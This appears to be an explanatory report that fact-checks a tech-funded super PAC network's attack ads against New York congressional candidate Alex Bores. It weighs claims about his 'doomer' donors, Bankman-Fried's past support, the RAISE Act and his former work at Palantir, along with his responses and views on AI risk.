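Bores co-hosted the event, which raised money for Governor Hochul. The story appeared while the bill was awaiting her decision, and a voter could reasonably dislike seeing the bill's supporters at a fundraiser for her. Large technology firms were also lobbying over the bill. The fundraiser is evidence of how the bill's supporters sought influence after Bores introduced it in March, but it is poor evidence of why he introduced it.

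The narrator's present tense was also misleading. FTX had collapsed three years earlier and its founder, Bankman-Fried, was in prison, which led one Slashdot reader to ask how he could still be funding anything. The network could answer that "funded" referred to the past. Bankman-Fried had given to groups working on AI risk before FTX failed, and people who work at similar groups later donated to Bores. But then the claim is only that some of Bores's donors worked in a field to which Bankman-Fried had once given money. The quoted script doesn't mention any specific group.

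In March 2026 Think Big returned to the subject in a mailer. According to CoinDesk's *Sam Bankman Fried’s past political cash gives AI PAC fuel*, the mailer told voters that Bores had once received more than $100,000 in support from Bankman-Fried and that "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores for Congress", and urged them to "do better than Bores". The claim about past support has a basis in fact, but the claim about "buddies" again relied on membership of a movement, and CoinDesk's account names no friend of Bankman-Fried's among the donors.

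The word "doomer" does not appear in the quoted parts of the December ad's narration or the mailer. Vlasto's known uses of it about Bores were in remarks to journalists. Nguyen (2026) noted in *Anthropic and OpenAI take their beef to the midterm elections* that the network also used "doomerism" for its rivals Public First and Anthropic. Izaguirre (2026) reported in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* that when a Think Big television ad addressed Bores's motives in June, it said corporate interests had "bought and sold" him.

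So the word seems to have been used mainly with the press, though this is not certain, because Think Big sent a lot of mail and reporters quoted only some of it. A filing by Think Big (2026) lists another $81,618 for direct mail about Bores on 11 June, less than two weeks before the vote.

The word "doomer" did circulate on social media. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors the AI industry, connected two X accounts to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit for issue ads. One account, "Doomers are dumb", mocked doomers. The other, "John Doomer", posed as an opponent of AI and posted violent messages, including a picture of an assault rifle, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Neither account was an ad against Bores, but if the reporting is right, a group allied with his opponents ran both.

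There was a practical reason to keep the word "doomer" out of ads: a retired teacher on the Upper East Side, unlike a reporter who covers AI, probably does not know what it is supposed to mean. The ads could mention Bankman-Fried without explaining who he was.

### Bankman-Fried's help in 2022

Bores first ran for the State Assembly in 2022, when Bankman-Fried was one of the largest donors in Democratic politics and did not yet face criminal charges. A Think Big spokesperson said that Bores "raked in over $100,000" from Bankman-Fried's network that year and would not acknowledge it. CoinDesk confirmed the amount from state election filings. It also found that Bankman-Fried's political committee had helped only one other candidate for state office in New York, Lieutenant Governor Antonio Delgado.

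CoinDesk called this money "support" and "help", which could mean either a contribution or independent spending. Almost all the evidence points to independent spending, which Bores could not legally have directed. Bankman-Fried spent mainly through Protect Our Future, a super PAC. City & State's *A cryptocurrency billionaire is spending big in New York congressional primaries* (2022) reported that he provided nearly all of its funding. According to Newsday, it paid for ads and mailings unconnected to the campaigns. Kim, in *Pro-technology PAC attacks candidate over alleged receipt of Sam Bankman-Fried funds*, describes the help to Bores as "indirect support". New York also capped contributions to Assembly candidates far below $100,000, so one committee could not lawfully have given him that much. A sister group, Guarding Against Pandemics, had a conventional committee that could give to candidates,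 so a small part of the total could have been a contribution.

"Raked in" was therefore the wrong phrase for most or all of the money. The mailer's word, "support", was fair.

Bores did have a connection to the people behind the spending. The Intercept's *FTX-Backed PACs Expand the Crypto Lobby in Congress* (2022) reported that Gabe Bankman-Fried, Sam's brother, who ran Guarding Against Pandemics, co-hosted a fundraiser for Bores's Assembly campaign. Money from a fundraiser does go to the candidate. Some candidates kept more distance. Carlina Rivera, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, publicly rejected any super PAC spending on her behalf, while noting that she couldn't stop it.

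The help may also have made a difference, because fewer than 500 votes decided Bores's 2022 primary and $100,000 pays for a lot of mail in one Assembly district. Think Big could have accurately said that a network funded by Bankman-Fried helped Bores into office. Its spokesperson instead said that Bankman-Fried had a role in "bankrolling his political career", but there is no evidence of any money from Bankman-Fried after 2022.

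This history has little bearing on the RAISE Act. Protect Our Future's stated purpose was to elect people who would take pandemics seriously, and its critics suspected that its real aim was to win allies for the cryptocurrency industry, but neither purpose concerned AI. The closest link is that both brothers were effective altruists, and the people in that movement who focus on pandemics also worry about AI. Bores did not take up AI legislation until 2024, more than a year after FTX failed.

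Bankman-Fried's money also did not go to only one kind of politician. CoinDesk counted 196 members of Congress, more than a third of the total, who had received support from him or other FTX executives. A month after its critical article, The Intercept itself took $500,000 from his foundation for reporting on pandemics.

### The donors of 2025

The donations to Bores's congressional campaign are better evidence for the network's case because they are recent, large and partly from people whose main concern is AI. Politico Magazine reported that in the last quarter of 2025 he received about $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups, many of which grew out of effective altruism. Another $364,000 came from employees of the major AI companies.

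Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* analyzed federal filings through March 2026 and found $186,000 in donations from Anthropic employees alone. Anthropic's staff gave the most to Bores and Scott Wiener, the California legislator behind SB 53. Bores also received donations from people at Coefficient Giving, the research groups Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main donor, so it had a reason to play down the connection but reported it in detail.

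| When | Source of support | Amount | Where the bill stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Bankman-Fried's network, mostly or entirely independent spending | Over $100,000 | Bores had not yet taken up AI |
| October to December 2025 | Donors affiliated with AI safety groups | About $420,000 | The legislature had passed it in June |
| October to December 2025 | Employees of major AI companies | $364,000 | The legislature had passed it in June |
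| Up to March 2026 | Anthropic employees, probably including some of the row above | $186,000 | Hochul had signed it in December |

These contributions went to the campaign itself, and Bores could spend them as he liked. An individual could give at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, so the $420,000 must have come from at least 60 people. The donors were a community whose members recruited one another in public.

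Appeals for Bores appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI, and on the Effective Altruism Forum. In October 2025 one supporter wrote that giving to Bores was among the most cost-effective donations he had ever seen. In an update the following spring, he estimated that $3,500 would win Bores about five votes. He advised readers who couldn't give to talk to acquaintances in the district, and he warned donors that the public record of their gift might keep them from getting a job later. Commenters disagreed about how serious this risk was for anyone hoping to work in the Trump administration.

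The support Leading the Future described was real. In May, Vlasto said in Politico's *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026) that Anthropic, its investors and the groups they fund had "funded [Bores's] campaign launch". People from the wider AI safety world did provide a good deal of the money Bores raised in his first quarter as a candidate.

### Does the money show why he wrote the bill?

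The network never set out its argument in full, but it requires three steps: these donors fear a catastrophe from AI, they give money to Bores, and therefore he wrote the bill to serve their ideology.

Many of the donors openly say they fear a catastrophe, but "doomer" exaggerates what some of them believe. One supporter who gave the legal maximum, and urged others to do the same, put the chance of human extinction from AI at about one in fifty. That is alarming if right, but someone who believes it still expects humanity to survive. Not all of them wanted to stop AI, either. A supporter whom the podcaster Liron Shapira interviewed preferred Bores to Senator Bernie Sanders because Bores wanted specific rules, while Sanders wanted a pause.

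They do also fund Bores, but he has other backers. The New York State AFL-CIO, the state's main labor federation, supported him, as The Nation (2026) reported. So did Our Revolution, a group that Sanders founded. Its director, Joseph Geevarghese, told Politico that Congress needed a voice against the tech industry "given the existential threat that AI poses". Vlasto replied that any support Bores had resulted from money from Anthropic and its allies. He did not explain how that money had led the labor federation to support Bores. Geevarghese's remark also shows that people outside effective altruism can call AI an existential threat.

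The donations cannot have caused the bill, because they arrived after it passed. Bores introduced the bill in March 2025, and the legislature passed it in June. Jerry Nadler announced his retirement in September, Bores entered the race in October, and the donations followed that autumn.

By their own account, the donors were attracted by the bill. The October appeal on LessWrong recommended Bores because he had championed the RAISE Act and would probably push for similar laws in Congress. Most people who give to politicians for the sake of a cause look for a candidate who already agrees with them. Bores already knew some of these donors from 2022, and he may have written the bill with future donations in mind, as politicians can. But that explanation is less simple, because he would have had to court them for a congressional campaign before there was an open seat to run for.

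The network's own messaging shows that donations are an unreliable guide to whom a politician serves. In February it released an online ad pointing out that employees of Palantir, Bores's former employer, were donating to him. If donations reveal whom he serves, Bores was serving Palantir, the doomers, and the AI companies whose staff had given him $364,000. Bores explained the donations from AI company staff by saying that "a lot of people in the industry want reasonable regulations". That explanation was convenient for him, but it fits the facts at least as well as the idea that he was working for all three groups.

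Leading the Future's donors would not want to be judged this way either. According to Obsolete, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told Wired that his political donations served the company's mission of spreading the benefits of AI to everyone. He may well believe that, but he also has an obvious financial interest in how governments regulate AI. Most of the individuals from AI safety groups who donated to Bores had no comparable stake in the RAISE Act.

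### What the text of the bill suggests

The bill itself is the strongest evidence for the network's account of Bores's motives. He could have written about biased hiring software, deepfakes or children's use of chatbots, which worry far more voters. Instead he wrote about weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that act without human control, the dangers that effective altruists who work on AI put first. These donors would probably have chosen the same subject.

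A legislator can share this priority without believing in doom, though. A single plane crash can kill more than 100 people, the bill's threshold for casualties, and governments require safety plans from airlines even though no one expects aviation to end the human race. A legislator who thought such an AI disaster was unlikely could still want the few companies able to cause one to write down how they would prevent it.

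Bores's revisions to the bill are hard to reconcile with an aim of appeasing the people most frightened of AI. His consultations with the AI industry dismayed some of his allies. A New York startup founder close to him told Politico Magazine that he had warned Bores, "Brother, these are not your friends." After those consultations, Bores gave up independent audits, which would have mattered a great deal to anyone who distrusted the companies' own safety claims. A sponsor trying to appease the most fearful would have had good reason to fight for them.

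The bill then passed by what the magazine called "huge margins". This counts heavily against Vlasto's claim that Bores was an "outlier", at least in Albany. Think Big spent nothing against Micah Lasher, although he co-sponsored the bill. The margins also show that a legislator did not have to be a doomer, or take money from doomers, to think the bill sensible. They do not establish Bores's own motive, because a politician can have a bad reason for proposing something that his colleagues support for good ones.

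The network's account of Bores's donors does not explain why Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill in the Senate. Gounardes had passed other technology laws over the industry's objections, and his dealings with its lobbyists had left him angry. "They will lie through their teeth," he said, to persuade legislators that having no regulation is best. He describes his motive as distrust of large companies.

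The Biden administration had obtained voluntary safety commitments from the AI companies, but Bores says that in 2024 he saw little prospect of Washington making them binding. "There wasn't a lot of progress being made," he said. Other states had begun to draft bills, so he drafted one too. He compared the danger to tobacco companies publicly denying that their products caused cancer when they knew otherwise. In an article for The Nation a week before the primary, Bores (2026) described the act as "the kind of basic transparency that most industries take for granted".

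Bores had reason to make the bill sound modest, and his phrase "basic transparency" leaves out the release ban in the June bill. Otherwise his account matches the text. The bill's main duties are roughly what someone would propose if they wanted to turn voluntary promises into law and stop companies from hiding what they knew. His interest in technology also predates any of the AI money. He ran in 2022 on the idea that "one person in Albany should know how tech works".

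Bores probably shares some of his donors' fears, since he chose to write about catastrophes and has kept campaigning on the subject. But Vlasto produced no statement in which Bores predicted disaster. In November Bores told Wired that he wanted to regulate AI "so that the future is one that benefits all of us", a remark that City & State quoted. Even if he privately expected disaster, that would not make the bill a bad one. As Adelstein told Roytburg about the movement's billionaires, the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it".

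Leading the Future's later support for the amended law further weakens the charge. That law still addresses catastrophes, so the network cannot easily argue that Bores was an ideologue for being concerned about them when he wrote the bill.

To prove that Bores was appeasing his donors, the network would have needed evidence, such as an email or an early draft, that he changed the bill at their request. It published none, and his best-documented change, removing the audits, was one the AI companies had wanted.

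## Why did the ads turn to Palantir and immigration enforcement, and was the charge true?

In late January 2026, about six weeks after its ad on the RAISE Act, Think Big released a 30-second ad about Bores's former job at Palantir, which he left in 2019. Palantir supplies software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026), a New York Times podcast interview with Bores, opens with the ad's audio. "He made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling the tech for ICE," the narrator says, then accuses Bores of "powering their deportations while making bank" and adds that "ICE is powered by Bores's tech."

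The ad featured "anxious electronic music" and images of paramilitaries in the street, according to Michelle Goldberg's New York Times column *A Congressional Candidate Feared by the Tech Oligarchs* (2026). It also showed Bores's LinkedIn page, according to Wright's CNN report *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*. The narrator said, "Manhattan is smarter than that."

City & State reported that Think Big initially spent $326,000 running the ad on television and online, almost three times what it had spent on the December ad. ICE raids and the killing of Renee Good by ICE agents in Minneapolis were leading the national news at the time. By the Monday after Think Big bought the airtime, federal agents had killed two people in the city. Micah Lasher had gone there over the weekend to join the protests.

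The network continued on the subject in early February with an online spot about Palantir employees who were donating to Bores. By the end of that month, its ads and mailers were calling him an "expert in hypocrisy", according to *Meet the UES Candidate Running to Represent Both the UES and UWS* (Saltonstall, 2026), an interview on the local news site West Side Rag.

### Bores's job and Palantir's contract

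Bores joined Palantir as a data scientist in November 2014 and left in March 2019, after four years and four months, which several accounts round up to five years. For almost the last year and a half, he helped lead the company's partnerships with the federal government. When he left, he was among the handful of people running its federal business, according to City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance*.

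ICE was a Palantir customer the whole time. Its Homeland Security Investigations division pursues crimes such as drug and human trafficking, while its Enforcement and Removal Operations division deports people. Much of the argument about Bores depends on which division used Palantir's software and when.

| Date | Bores | Palantir and ICE |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Joins Palantir | Palantir already works for ICE |
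| 2017 | By his account, refuses to take on immigration cases for the Justice Department | Palantir says it works only with the investigations division; The Intercept reports that the deportation division uses its system too |
| 2018 | Has his name on a patent for a database system | Critics inside and outside the company want it to drop the contract |
| March 2019 | Leaves for another company | The contract is months from renewal |
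| August 2019 | Works elsewhere | Palantir and ICE renew the contract |
| January 2026 | Runs for Congress and wants to abolish ICE | Palantir has a much larger role in deportations |

### Was it "Bores's tech"?

Bores says he never worked on the ICE contract and never had the clearance within Palantir to do so. He told The Ezra Klein Show that he worked with the Justice Department, with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on tracking epidemics, and with Veterans Affairs on hospital staffing. He calls this the "federal civilian side" of the business, a label that could also cover ICE, which is a civilian agency. But in the statements reporters quoted, Vlasto never named an ICE project that Bores worked on.

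Bores's account of Palantir's Justice Department contract is the most detailed evidence against the charge. He said the contract required Palantir and the department to agree on three types of case for the software to handle. When he met the department's new leaders in early 2017, after Donald Trump took office, they asked for help with opioids, violent crime and civil immigration. He recalled saying "We're not touching that" about civil immigration, and he accepted the other two.

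Alyssa Cass, a spokesperson for Bores's campaign, gave City & State a shorter version of the same story. Both versions come from his side, and a copy of the contract would be better evidence. If the story is right, he used his authority to keep Palantir's software out of some immigration cases, which is close to the opposite of the narrator's accusation. It would also mean he knew early in 2017 what the new administration wanted from Palantir and stayed for two more years.

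The patent is the only specific technology in the dispute. Bores's campaign said that Palantir used the software for the Justice Department, to read "loan tapes" (bank files of loan details), and never for ICE. Vlasto offered no evidence that work on this patent had helped ICE. The network could argue that Palantir builds its products for different customers on shared software, so work for one customer can help another, and ICE might still be using something Bores helped to make. The same would be true of nearly every engineer who worked there.

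The narrator's present tense, "is powered", is harder to defend. Palantir's work for ICE in 2026 was very different from its work in 2019. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025) contrasts the company's current role with the earlier position of its chief executive, Alex Karp, who used to say that he had walked away from contracts that targeted minorities. WIRED's *Palantir Employees Are Starting to Wonder if They’re the Bad Guys* dates the company's emergence as the "technological backbone" of Trump's immigration enforcement to the autumn of 2025. ELITE, the app that ICE uses to choose targets, is a new product (Loftus, 2026, *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*). Bores had left Palantir more than six years before that expansion.

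However, if The Intercept was right in 2017, deportation officers were using a Palantir system while Bores worked there. He has more or less accepted this, telling Klein that, as far as he understood, the company was not stopping the administration from using its software for immigration. He didn't think Palantir had built features specifically for deportations in those years, but added, "I could be wrong about that."

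No reporter has published Bores's Palantir salary, but he must have made hundreds of thousands of dollars there. Even $46,000 a year would have added up to about $200,000 over his time at the company, and data scientists at large technology companies earn a much higher salary than that. The narrator was wrong to say that he made the money by building and selling technology for ICE. Think Big could accurately have said that Bores spent four years earning a good salary at a company that worked for ICE and that he helped run its federal business, which would still have hurt him in this district.

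The narrator also said that Bores was "running from his past", although the ad was showing his public LinkedIn page and he had been giving interviews about Palantir since at least 2022. He did tell the story in the way that suited him best.

Two current and three former Palantir employees called the campaign opportunistic in interviews for Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*. Some thought the ads misrepresented Bores's record, and others said the company's approach to ICE had changed since he left. Five people are a tiny sample of Palantir's thousands of employees, and those willing to talk to a reporter about Bores may have been his friends. Still, former colleagues were in a better position than Vlasto to know what he had worked on.

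### Why did he leave?

Bores presents his resignation as a point in his favor. In 2022 he said he quit when Palantir decided to renew the ICE contract "without putting in safeguards that I was recommending". Cass said he planned to leave once it was clear that Palantir would let the deportation division use its software. She added that he gave up an offer of stock options and declined to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

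The dates mostly fit this account. Palantir renewed the contract five months after Bores left, so he cannot have been reacting to the renewal itself. Cass said Bores had expected it, and Bores told Klein that executives had already made clear they would renew without a ban on deportation work. He left about two years after public criticism of the contract began, and only once he had another job, at Merlon.ai, which sold anti-money-laundering software to banks. City & State remarked that he "didn't leave quickly". When its reporter asked how he had objected inside the company, he gave no details beyond conversations with colleagues.

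In his statement to CNN, Bores said he had chosen principle over "millions of dollars". The options might be worth that much now, since Palantir's market value has risen more than tenfold since 2022, but the figure is hard to check without knowing how many options the company offered him. He also could not have known in 2019 what they would later be worth.

On 13 February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* reported on a workplace complaint that raised questions about Bores's account of why he left Palantir. According to Klein's summary of the report, about five days before Bores left, the company's human resources department warned him about sexually explicit comments to a co-worker. In his exit interview, Bores reportedly said he was leaving because of burnout and too much travel.

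Bores told Klein that there was no sexual harassment claim against him, that Palantir did not discipline him, and that the matter had nothing to do with his departure. He said he had retold a story about a business presentation, someone who disliked the story spoke to human resources, and the department dropped the matter after one conversation with him. He said he had never seen notes from the exit interview. According to Bores, the Bloomberg reporter told him she did not have them either and was relying on what executives had told her. He also said Palantir asked him to come back a year later.

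The complaint reveals little about why Bores left. He says he had been interviewing for months before he had an offer, and a warning in his last week could not have started that search. The exit interview matters more, because if he did mention burnout and travel, he either had other reasons for leaving or preferred not to argue about ICE on his way out. People often give an employer the least awkward of several true reasons. Bores said that current employees had confirmed hearing him object to the ICE work, so his objections were probably real and probably contributed to his decision. He usually presents them as his whole reason for leaving, which the evidence does not establish.

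### The donations from Palantir employees

The claim in the February spot was true, and Bores had published the numbers himself. After he raised $1.2 million on his first day as a candidate in October 2025, someone on X asked how much had come from Palantir. He replied that its employees had given $15,200, a little over 1 percent of the total. That figure left out former employees, whom he could not easily search for. Current and former Palantir employees had also donated to both of his Assembly campaigns.

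By February, other Democrats were giving away money they had received from Palantir employees. Senator John Hickenlooper and Representative Jason Crow of Colorado promised tens of thousands of dollars to immigrant rights groups to offset such donations from over the years. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, who was running for the Senate in Illinois, had to defend himself during a debate for taking donations from the company's chief technology officer. Voters could fairly ask why Bores, who had quit over the ICE contract, took money from people who still worked at Palantir. The donors may have been old colleagues who agreed with him, but the ad's critics and its makers were both guessing about the donors' reasons.

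### The cease-and-desist letter

The weekend after the ICE ad appeared, Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of "false and defamatory statements". The campaign said the ad endangered his life's work by claiming that he had "ever enabled, worked for, or profited from supporting ICE".

The campaign also wrote to the television stations. This was more promising because stations can refuse a super PAC's ad and can be sued for airing it, whereas federal law forbids them to censor a candidate's own ads. According to the letter, Think Big had placed its order so late on Friday that the stations could not pull the ad over the weekend.

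Lupe Todd-Medina, a Democratic strategist, told City & State that campaigns send such letters when they think an opponent has gone beyond gamesmanship and is "just outright lying". She was speaking generally, not about this ad. Bores had a good case that the narrator's "building and selling" claim was false. His denial that he had "profited" was weaker, because payments from ICE, among other customers, helped cover his salary. To win a defamation suit, he would have had to prove, as a public figure, that Think Big knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, and Think Big could have pointed to his job title and his dates at the company.

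Vlasto did not back down. In a statement that also complained about "doomer" supporters, he accused Bores of posturing "for political gain" after spending years "working inside the very systems he attacks". Accusing Bores of working inside a system is much milder than accusing him of building and selling technology for ICE, and easier to defend.

Vlasto then demanded that Bores disclose everything about his time at Palantir, including what he had worked on, whether those products "were used in the company's relationship with ICE", and how much he had earned. But Think Big had already told viewers that Bores's technology powered ICE and that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from it. Vlasto was asking Bores for evidence that Think Big should have had before it ran the ad. If Vlasto had known of an ICE project that Bores worked on, he would have had good reason to publish it.

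The campaign repeated on Monday that Bores's work had not overlapped with the ICE contract. A full list of his projects would have been more convincing than another denial, although some may have been confidential.

It was unclear that Monday whether any station planned to drop the ad. The attack continued after the letter. In April, Klein told listeners that voters in the district might have seen "endless attacks" on Bores.

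### Why Think Big changed the subject

Bores had more or less predicted this. He said the network would not attack him on AI, thinking partly of similar tech-funded groups that had attacked candidates on better-known issues. The first ad did attack him on AI, but the second did not.

In *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, Vlasto explained why the ads raised ICE: "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue." He added that when the network enters a race, "we're going to run the campaign that's most effective."

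The polls help explain why AI was not that issue. Gallup had found broad support for AI safety rules among Americans, and Politico Magazine reported that support for regulation was especially strong among Democrats. So in December, Think Big had asked these voters to reject Bores for doing something most of them probably liked. The polls were national, and people can favor AI rules without choosing a member of Congress on that basis. But few Manhattan Democrats were likely to vote against Bores because he wanted to regulate AI.

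City & State expected the race to depend on how the candidates would fight Trump, and most of them wanted to abolish ICE. Bores was among the most outspoken and had called for the impeachment of Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary. She had suggested that his comments about Renee Good's death could incite violence. By connecting him to ICE, Think Big attacked one of his strengths, because voters who believed the ad would consider his speeches against the agency hypocritical.

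A connection with Palantir was already embarrassing for a candidate, and people other than Think Big were using it in attacks. Before City & State reported on the letter, Kirsten John Foy, the head of a civil rights nonprofit called Arc of Justice, had criticized politicians whose careers were "deeply embedded in the very machinery" that sustains ICE. He did not answer when the magazine asked whether he was working with another candidate or a PAC. In the neighboring district, another super PAC attacked Brad Lander, the former city comptroller, for keeping city money in "ICE-linked Palantir". The New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026) asked the company's directors to commission an independent review of its work for ICE and the rest of the Department of Homeland Security.

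Goldberg saw a contradiction in this. *Tech Oligarchs are constantly lying to you!* (Coventina, 2026) reproduces a longer extract from her column, in which she argued that AI, ICE and Palantir were all unpopular with New York City Democrats. The network wanted to stop politicians from restraining AI, she wrote, yet it was "happy to exploit public suspicion of the technology" to do so.

Bores had another explanation for the change. He told Saltonstall that the first ads were "really targeted at Gov. Kathy Hochul", to persuade her not to sign his bill, and that the network decided to make an example of him once she had signed it. The dates are consistent with this, since an ad about the bill had less purpose after 19 December. Vlasto has described the December ad as a way to present Bores as an outlier, and both accounts could be true. Any competent consultant might have recommended the January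 ad that month, even without either of these motives.

Some of Bores's supporters exaggerated how completely the network avoided AI in its ads. The Effective Altruism Forum post *consider supporting alex bores* said that Leading the Future left AI safety out of its attack ads because its position was "wildly unpopular". That fits the ICE ad well enough, but the December ad was mostly about AI regulation.

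### Joe Lonsdale and the charge of hypocrisy

Bores in turn accused the network of hypocrisy, because one of its founding supporters, the investor Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. "They profited off of it," Bores said of the ICE contract in his statement to CNN, "and are now using those funds to lie to New Yorkers and attack me." When Lonsdale discussed the network on CNBC in November, he complained about "crazy populists" and a patchwork of AI rules.

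Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's arm for Republican races, and not to Think Big. Federal filings support him. American Mission listed only two donors, Leading the Future and Lonsdale's company, according to *The Campaign Against a Former Employee*, Developments Today's summary of Fast Company's reporting. Think Big got its money from Leading the Future and Ron Conway, and Lonsdale was not among Leading the Future's contributors in 2025. On the public record, then, none of Lonsdale's money paid for the ICE ad.

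City & State called this "a technical distinction", and it is a thin one. The same strategists ran both arms, and Leading the Future gave the same amount to each. Lonsdale's donations to the Republican arm reduced the amount the network had to raise elsewhere. He had also lent his name to the whole project when it launched. If Palantir's work for ICE had troubled him, he could have objected to the ad, but there is no sign that he did.

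But Bores and his sympathizers overstated the connection. He told Fast Company that "the cofounder of Palantir started a Super PAC", although Lonsdale was one of several founding supporters and a far less prominent donor than Andreessen Horowitz or the Brockmans. Crooked Media's *This Candidacy Is a Test Case for AI Regulation* (2026), the page for a podcast episode with Bores, wrongly implies that Palantir itself was running ads against him. In February, CNN corrected its own story to clarify that Palantir's current executives were not among Leading the Future's donors.

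One former Palantir employee mocked the idea that it was principled for a founder to denounce his own company's employees for the company's choices. The hypocrisy is a good reason to doubt that the network cared about deportations, but it has no bearing on whether the ad was accurate. The stronger objection, which would apply no matter who paid for the ad, is that Think Big told voters that Bores built and sold technology for ICE and never produced evidence that he had.

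## How did Bores answer?

Bores used a cease-and-desist letter to try to get the ICE ad taken off the air. More often, he publicized the network's attacks himself and used them to raise money. He began doing this on 17 November 2025, the day Leading the Future named him as its first target.

### Credentials, fundraising and thanks

Bores first replied by citing his qualifications. In a statement to CNBC, which Newsio reposted, he listed a master's degree in computer science, two patents and nearly a decade of work in tech. If the network was scared of "people who understand their business regulating their business", he said, "they are telling on themselves." This addressed the word "uninformed" in the strategists' statement, but not their claims about China or differing state laws. It also drew attention to his tech career, which included more than four years at Palantir. Think Big built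 its January ad around those years.

Later that morning he asked for donations on X from anyone who didn't want "Trump mega-donors writing all tech policy". At a workshop in Washington the same day, he said he did not enjoy having millions of dollars against him, but he appreciated the network's openness about attacking him because he might regulate big tech. "I just basically forward that to my constituents," he said, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*. After the network's February ad about his Palantir donors, he thanked it again, this time for its "transparency", and claimed it was admitting that he was "the biggest obstacle to our quest for unbridled power", though nobody at the network had said that.

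Bores admitted that the announcement rattled him at first. He then decided that the attention helped him stand out in a crowded field, which was a reasonable view for a state legislator running against a Kennedy. In February he told NBC that only his campaign and the super PAC's had raised "millions of dollars — plural." He thereby cast the primary, in which he faced Micah Lasher, Jack Schlossberg and George Conway, as a contest between himself and Leading the Future.

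Bores was still making the same argument a week before the vote, in his essay for The Nation, *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026). He called the network's spending "a credential" and said he welcomed it, much as Franklin Roosevelt told a crowd in 1936 that he welcomed the hatred of his wealthy opponents.

### "Trump mega-donors"

Bores gave his fullest account of the network's motives on 7 May to the New York Editorial Board, a panel of local journalists, which published the transcript as *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026). One panelist, Nicole Gelinas, said she got several texts a day saying Bores was a terrible person. Bores, who lived in the district, got them too. He blamed "three Trump mega-donors": Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

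He was right about who was paying, since those men, along with Brockman's wife and Andreessen Horowitz, had supplied nearly all of Leading the Future's money. The Associated Press also described Brockman and Andreessen as Trump donors, in a passage quoted in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026). But the label could leave voters thinking the network worked for Trump. NBC had reported in October 2025 that his administration was frustrated with Leading the Future over its ties to Democratic operatives.

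The label also has the same weakness as the network's argument about Bores's donors. Bores judged the network by its donors' other political donations, much as Vlasto judged Bores by who gave him money. Neither argument shows whether a bill is badly drafted, and someone who gives millions to Trump can still be right that it is.

The network's strategists had called Bores's bill "ideological", and he also used that word against his opponents, telling the panel that "an ideological set of AI billionaires" wanted no regulation at all. He said that about 10 percent of Americans agreed with them, another 10 percent wanted to pretend AI didn't exist, and he belonged to the 80 percent in between. Gallup's finding that 80 percent of adults wanted safety rules even if they slowed AI development supports his figure for the middle group. He cited no poll for the two smaller groups.

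Ben Smith, another of the journalists, pointed out that Bores's own wealthy supporters were by then outspending the network. Bores said others had come in "to try to support and equalize". When Smith brought up Anthropic, Bores changed the subject to the employees of other AI companies who also supported him. He did not criticize billionaires who spent money to support him.

In February he had called the network's strategists "liars" for saying they wanted a national standard. In May he said more mildly that their actions contradicted their words. He argued that if they truly wanted a national framework, "they'd be supporting me", because he had proposed one. That doesn't follow, because someone could sincerely want a national standard and oppose his. He told the same panel that states should in most cases be free to pass stricter rules than Washington's, while the industry wants a federal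 law that stops states from doing so.

### Did he answer the "doomer" charge?

Bores mostly did not address the word. Neither it nor his effective altruist donors came up in the Editorial Board interview or in his 93-minute conversation with Ezra Klein in April. When Politico Magazine asked about his donations from the AI world, he talked about people in the industry and left out the larger sum from donors affiliated with AI safety groups.

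Bores's campaign made fun of the word "doomer" but did not answer the accusation. In a passage that *consider supporting alex bores* appears to quote from the campaign, the writer complained that the super PAC had taken grievances from "tech Twitter" and mailed them to people who had "never heard the word 'doomer' and would not like it if they had". This suggests that some of the vocabulary reached voters by mail, though the passage quotes no mailer. Bores may have thought that rebutting an unfamiliar insult would only teach it to voters.

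He was more forthcoming about the risk itself. Smith asked for his "p-doom", a half-joking term for the probability that AI causes the apocalypse. Bores refused to give a number but said it was high enough to concern the federal government. He said Washington should act if the chance of human extinction is "measurable in percentage points". He added that the median AI researcher puts the risk at 10 percent, and answered "I think so" when Smith asked whether that was reasonable.

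That figure is at the high end of researchers' estimates. In a large 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. The questions covered permanent loss of human power as well as extinction.

Smith also asked whether Bores agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues in a recent book that everyone will die if anyone builds a superhuman AI. Bores said no. He said he had read the book with interest and had "some disagreements on the exact calculations".

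He had gone further on The Ezra Klein Show, where he said he saw no reason companies would not build a superintelligence, meaning an AI more capable than any human. He wanted to slow development until researchers had made much more progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If he had a magic wand, he said, "I would slow things down until we had better guarantees." When they discussed a future in which machines do all the work, Klein suggested that Bores must think the current path led to dystopia. "Yeah," Bores answered, "but I think we have the chance to change it."

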